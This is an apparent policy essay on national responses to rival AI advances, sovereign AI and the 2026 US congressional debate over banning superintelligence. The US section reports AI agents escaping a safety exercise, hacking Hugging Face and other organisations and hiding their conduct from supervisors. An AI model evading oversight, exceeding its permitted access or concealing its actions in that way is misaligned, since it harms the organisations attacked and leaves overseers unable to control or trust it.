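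In June the US government showed how easily it could cut off that access. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreigners everywhere, including the company's foreign employees. According to Mint's opinion article *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, the order cited a way of getting round the models' safeguards. Washington later lifted the ban. A report from The Register, reposted by SoylentNews (2026), counts two American interventions against Mythos. A copy of the model in Mumbai would have been of little use under such an order, because Anthropic would still have had to switch it off.

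The ban strengthened the case for national models, at least in South Korea. In July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a Korean model for finding software flaws, which he hoped to bring into use by the end of 2026 and eventually develop into a rival to Mythos. This extended an existing programme, as the government planned to add security data to the training material of a model Korean developers were already building. In March, before Mythos appeared, it had announced an investment of 10 trillion won ($6.7 billion) in AI, with the stated aim of fostering a Korean Nvidia (APP's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*).

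Britain's banks had a more immediate complaint about access to Anthropic's Mythos, which only a few of them, mainly the British operations of American lenders, had in mid-July. Harriet Rees, a bank executive whom the finance ministry had appointed to promote AI, told Reuters that Britain needed its own infrastructure and models and could not wait two years (*UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). She also recommended closer ties with Chinese and French developers, which would give banks more choice but still leave them dependent on foreign suppliers. The finance minister, Rachel Reeves, said she had set out a serious plan for AI sovereignty. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, instead asked the United States for more cooperation, because no country could seal itself off from the risk.

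In September Australia's cyber chief urged Anthropic and OpenAI to train advanced models in Australia, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Training them there would bring computing centres and expertise to the country, but the companies would still own the models and remain subject to American law.

Ministers and officials made these demands in India, South Korea and Australia, and legislators do not seem to have led them. The clearest parliamentary demand was in Britain, where the committee that had described the American restrictions wanted a strategy for sovereign AI capability. That is broader than a demand for a British equivalent of Mythos, and the government could meet it with chips, skills and contracts. The Mint article argues that India does not need a general-purpose model to rival Claude, and that sovereignty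 means that the tools the government depends on use Indian data, run in India and keep working whatever a foreign government orders.

### What gave way

The table counts days from the opening of the Tokyo conference, the last game in Seoul or the release of R1. The Genesis Mission had no single foreign trigger, so its count starts with the commission's proposal.

| Government and event | Reluctance beforehand | Who pressed | Time to announcement | What it promised | What followed |
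|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Fifth Generation | Lighthill's review; dislike of industrial subsidies | Researchers and electronics firms | 556 days | £350m programme, £200m of it public | Technical aims largely met; few products |
| United States, Fifth Generation | Stricter control of research money | DARPA, then Congress | 739 days | Machine intelligence | $1bn spent; goal not reached |
| South Korea, AlphaGo | No declared limit | Press | 2 days | 1tn won over five years | Analysts still thought the country well behind |
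| China, AlphaGo | No declared limit | Scientists and officials | 480 days | World leadership by 2030 | Strong firms, some with private money |
| United States, R1 | No limit on building | Legislators and investors | 9 days to the first bill | Curbs on China | Agency bans; Hawley's bill stalled |
| India, R1 | Doubts about the value of a national model | Technology minister | 10 days | A model within ten months | Large models after nearly 13 months |
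| European Union, R1 | Limited public money; strict rules | Commission and industry | 22 days | €200bn, mostly private | Liability proposal dropped; delay to AI Act proposed |
| United States, Genesis Mission | Reliance on private firms | Advisory commission and Energy Department | 370 days | Shared AI system for science | 24 partners within a month |
| India, Mythos | No declared limit | Finance and technology officials | Weeks | Local hosting and access | No assurance from Anthropic by May |
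| South Korea, Mythos | No declared limit | Science minister | About three months | Security model by end of 2026 | Built on an existing project |
| Britain, Mythos | No declared limit | MPs, banks and a government adviser | About three months | Plan for AI sovereignty | Wider access still uncertain in July |

None of these governments abandoned a promise not to build an AI capability, so the table supports the claim that they relaxed their caution about spending or regulation instead. But several relaxed it less than the table and their announcements suggest. Britain took the Alvey money from existing allocations, private investors supplied most of the European total, and the Genesis Mission relied on laboratories the government already owned.

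The quickest announcements are the weakest evidence of what a rival's advance caused. India could promise a model only ten days after the rival's advance because it already had a budget and a tender. Britain took 556 days because ministers had to approve a new kind of programme and argue about who would pay. An official who sees a large figure announced within a fortnight of a rival's success can ask for the date of the first draft to check whether the plan came first.

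The table also leaves out governments that watched the same events and announced nothing, so it cannot show how often a rival's advance leads to a programme. Hardly any of the governments it lists had a declared limit on the capability in question, so it cannot show how well such a limit would have held.

There is little evidence on real limits. Japan issued its guidelines against fully autonomous lethal weapons in June 2025, five months after R1, which suggests that alarm about a Chinese chatbot does not automatically affect weapons policy. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's rule on AI in nuclear decisions in June 2026 without any particular Chinese demonstration beforehand.

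The clearest override came from a company, Google. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after R1's release, it dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, citing global competition for AI leadership. Google had made the pledge after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and could drop it without a vote in parliament. If the hypothetical minister relies on private firms to keep the country's limit, the firms' promises need as much attention as the government's.

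## The United States in 2026: Congress, the president and the pace of AI

In the United States in the second half of 2026, many legislators and voters wanted a limit on AI, but President Trump refused one, citing competition with China as a reason. Shastri had faced the opposite pressure, having to hold a limit while much of his party wanted a weapon. No federal law restricted how capable an AI system could be, so supporters of a limit had to establish one, as the scientists advising Truman had tried to do in 1949. The president had no need to start a programme because American companies were already building the most advanced models, and his decision was whether to slow their work.

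### From the June hearing to the November elections

Trump had made the argument about China before. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), he presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China.

On 11 June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI with "American Dominance" in its title. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, said no contest mattered more for the country's future than beating China in AI (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). Members of both parties wanted to keep advanced American chips out of China, but they disagreed about rules for American firms. Several Republicans argued that restricting those firms too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors (IANS, *AI race with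 China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing*, 2026). Later that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, 2026).

The AI incidents reported that summer involved American systems. In July more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision, escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes all these incidents.

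On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Trump replied two days later that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Questioning their motives was reasonable, since a slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect the leading firms. But some employees of these companies went further than their leaders and publicly endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

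Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". It is hard to know exactly what he meant, because he said in the same speech that official documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he did not know the word already had a specific meaning. A few days later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

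At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. It relied mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but left room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord gave people who wanted binding limits some of the checks they had asked for, but no official could use it to stop a company from training a model.

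Xi Jinping had visited Washington the week before. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the American side announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. Agreeing to talk did not commit either government to limit its own models, and the Associated Press mentioned no agreement with China in its 4 December account of the American debate.

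Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress would not meet until January.

### The ban and the narrower bills

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, three weeks after announcing it with a broader definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. An existing model that writes software, drafts contracts and translates dozens of languages might have qualified. The bill as introduced covered only systems that exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the sponsors'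 release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, though lawyers could still dispute how many domains count as "most".

The other half of the definition covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, regardless of how well it performs at anything else.

The bill would also ban what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists them as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But a strict reading of "deceive humans" could cover models that companies already have, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their conduct from the people supervising them.

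Under the rules of a new AI department, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. A person who broke or evaded the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved. The sponsors say they are holding firms to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. The bill would let the government decide when development must stop, a decision that each company now makes under its own pledge.

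The sponsors' summaries contain no exception for a Chinese breakthrough. The government would have to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic ban would apply with or without an agreement. Eisenhower's test moratorium, by contrast, let him resume testing once the Soviet Union did. If a Chinese advance frightened Congress, lawmakers would have no procedure for reconsidering the ban short of repeal.

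Other members of Congress proposed weaker measures. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information, report incidents and accept outside reviews. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the act was part of a package its sponsors had split up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The Science Committee approved 11 bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

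Two Senate bills would limit AI in very different ways. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Republican Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would have the government test advanced systems, including any approaching superintelligence, but the Senate had not debated it. Sanders's March 2026 bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's *artificial intelligence data center moratorium act*.

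| Proposal | What it would limit | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI until rules exist | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Trahan rewriting it in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing in advance, but developers must be able to shut systems down | Introduced in July |
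| Hawley's testing bill | Advanced systems that have not been through federal testing | No floor debate |
| Data centre moratorium | New and upgraded large data centres | In committee since March |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, revised | China's access to the most advanced chips | Under discussion for the annual defence bill |

The Los Angeles Times reported that the Sanders–Casar ban had little chance in a Republican Congress. The change of majority does not guarantee it a vote. Even sympathetic groups had reservations; Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, for example, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

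The FRONTIER Act may also be losing Republican support. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan was preparing a version that would override only weaker state laws and add rules for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to it, and his original draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. If Trahan goes ahead alone, the bill's provisions will be stronger, but Trump will be less likely to sign it.

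### What the voters were asked

In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Many Democrats treated the election result as a mandate to regulate AI.

The exit poll is weak evidence for that. It shows that voters cared, but not what they wanted, since someone who hoped for faster AI could also have said that the subject weighed heavily. It also combined two subjects, so a voter in Ohio may have been angry about an electricity bill, a noisy building or the loss of farmland and had no opinion about superintelligence.

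For voters worried about their electricity bills, cheaper power would be a good substitute for a limit on AI, but it would do nothing for those worried about losing control of the technology. If the government made technology companies pay for their own power stations, data centres would become less unpopular while the models inside them kept improving. In March the White House asked Congress to prevent surges in electricity costs, but did not ask it to limit what AI systems can do.

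Data centres also have an unusual pair of opponents in Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Such an alliance could pass a local building ban and then split over giving a federal department the power to approve software.

The 64% in the September poll comes closer to measuring support for a limit on capability, but people who think a technology is moving too fast may want warning labels, slower adoption at work or a complete halt. Few have had to weigh any of these against Chinese competition. Congress would learn far more from a survey that divided respondents into three groups than from another poll on the speed of AI. The first group would be asked whether the United States should pause the training of more powerful models, the second whether it should do so even if China did not, and the third whether it should do so under an agreement that both countries could check. If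 support were, hypothetically, 60% in the first group, 35% in the second and 55% in the third, legislators would know that most of the lost support depended on China's conduct.

Advocacy groups campaigned without waiting for better polls. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable launched an advertising campaign, costing at least $1 million, that called for a halt to all frontier AI development. It modelled the effort on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

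### Would a Chinese advance make limits untenable?

Trump put the case against limits most simply at the United Nations, where he said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If that is true, and if limits slow American companies but not Chinese ones, China will eventually overtake the United States. Congress would then panic and drop the limits, and the country would have lost its lead for nothing.

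This combines two claims: that limits would be dangerous once China caught up, and that politicians would abandon them, which could happen even if the danger were small. Supporters of limits mostly answer the first claim and say much less about the second.

One of their answers is that the American lead leaves time for a pause. Trump said in the same speech that the country was ahead of China "by a lot". This is a gap claim in reverse, and it weakens his argument, because the further ahead a country is, the less it risks by stopping for a while. But the estimates are not so comfortable. The leading Chinese models that outsiders have tested were roughly seven or eight months behind. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers went on at the same speed, the lead would last for

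*T* = *g*/*s*,

where *g* is the gap in months and *s* is China's speed during the pause as a fraction of its speed before. With a gap of eight months, the lead lasts eight months if China keeps its speed and 16 if it slows to half. It might well slow down, because Chinese developers learn from American models and need chips that American rules can restrict. Nobody knows by how much.

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill lasts until the new department is running and has written its rules, so it has no fixed length. The Department of Homeland Security opened within a few months of its founding law in 2002, but that law mostly combined existing agencies. A department that has to recruit AI specialists and then write rules for a fast-changing industry could easily need more than eight months. Congress could make the pause safer by assigning the initial work to an existing agency, or by setting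 an end date that Congress would have to vote to extend.

The lead can justify only a pause, because it will eventually run out. A permanent ban requires China to accept one too, or at least to be unable to build superintelligence. In an interview (Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*), Casar compared his plan with US efforts to reach agreements with an enemy during the Cold War. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser wanted an "enforceable, verifiable" deal.

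Verification is the difficulty. Suppose the two countries agreed to forbid any training run of more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A modern AI chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the work takes

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours.

A data centre with 10,000 chips could do this in 29 days. China has many buildings that could hold 10,000 chips, and satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or running an online shop. Inspectors would need access to the chips or to records of their use. A higher threshold would be easier to check, since far fewer sites could reach it, but it would permit more powerful models.

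The two sides also disagree about which should come first, a domestic pause or an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry opposed a compulsory pause before an agreement. They have a point, because a country that has already stopped has less to offer in return. Supporters can answer that Chinese officials have little reason to take an American proposal seriously while the American president promises to win. A compromise modelled on Eisenhower's 1958 offer would be a one-year pause above a high threshold, which the government could renew if China did the same.

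The last argument for restraint is that unsafe systems give a country no advantage. A general cannot rely on an AI agent that breaks into a friendly company during an exercise. The argument is strongest for superintelligence. If nobody can control the system, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and the danger is the same whether that country is the United States or China. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' plans to Russian roulette.

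The argument that a careless rival mainly endangers itself is much weaker for the models that exist now. OpenAI's agents behaved badly, but they were also effective hackers, and a state that wanted to harm an enemy might accept some accidents. A less careful rival may gain from a system until it is so powerful that its failures threaten its owner most.

Trump's own policy is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the first country to reach superintelligence would win everything. In December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments to China. The administration may have hoped to keep Chinese firms dependent on American hardware. But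 a government that believed the winner would take everything would probably restrict chips before it worried about safety audits.

### What a new Chinese demonstration would test

If a Chinese company published a model in March 2027 that equalled the best American one on the usual benchmarks, American testers could download it and check the claim within weeks. If the result held up, the argument that America's lead allows it to pause would be much weaker, at least for models of that kind. The result would not show that China had enough chips to run millions of copies, or that American companies had no better unreleased models.

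The effect on Congress is harder to predict. After DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, legislators mostly tried to hold China back. They still wanted to do so in late 2026, after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. A new Chinese model would probably first strengthen the demand for such restrictions. They are compatible with limits on AI at home and make those limits easier to defend, because they slow China during a pause.

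That would not protect the limits for long if the model were clearly better than any American model. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership. So far they have not had to choose between these goals, but a Chinese lead would force them to choose, and members who joined because of the Hugging Face attack might leave as a result.

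Voters would probably divide too. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use has no reason to drop that objection when a Chinese model appears. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might change their mind, because support for autonomous weapons rises when Americans read that rivals are developing them. But a person who fears that nobody can control these systems would have two countries' programmes to worry about, and might want an agreement more urgently.

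A different kind of demonstration could help supporters of limits. If Chinese AI agents escaped from a test and damaged a hospital network in Shanghai or Seoul, it would suggest that China and the United States had the same problem. The new channel between Washington and Beijing would have its first serious use. If Chinese officials explained what had happened within days and allowed outside experts to examine the logs, inspections would look more realistic. If they denied everything, Trump's refusal to slow down would gain support.

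### Who could change course

The new majorities are large, but not large enough to make law without Republicans. If every senator votes, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that can block most bills. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Chip controls might attract that many, but a ban on superintelligence almost certainly would not while Trump opposes it, so its supporters need either his signature or a different president in 2029.

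The House Energy and Commerce Committee has jurisdiction over the FRONTIER Act and could hold hearings on it early in 2027. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Without such a committee, a Chinese demonstration could lead to half a dozen separate hearings, with China hawks and safety experts appearing at different ones. The Senate Banking Committee could bring the two groups together, since it already deals with chip exports and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, wants both tighter exports and stronger rules for American firms.

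The executive branch could move faster. The Commerce Department controls chip licences, and on 16 November it closed one gap with a rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. In June Trump created a voluntary process for companies to show the government new models before release, and by late September he also planned an "AI Force" under a single official, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That official would probably be among the first to brief him on a Chinese breakthrough, and could recommend either speeding up the American effort or making the June process compulsory.

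Trump could change course with less embarrassment than one would expect from his speeches. He has said that the United States is far ahead, and he has signed an accord that allows for later regulation. He could therefore present a binding rule as something a country confident of its lead can accept, particularly if Xi accepted the same one.
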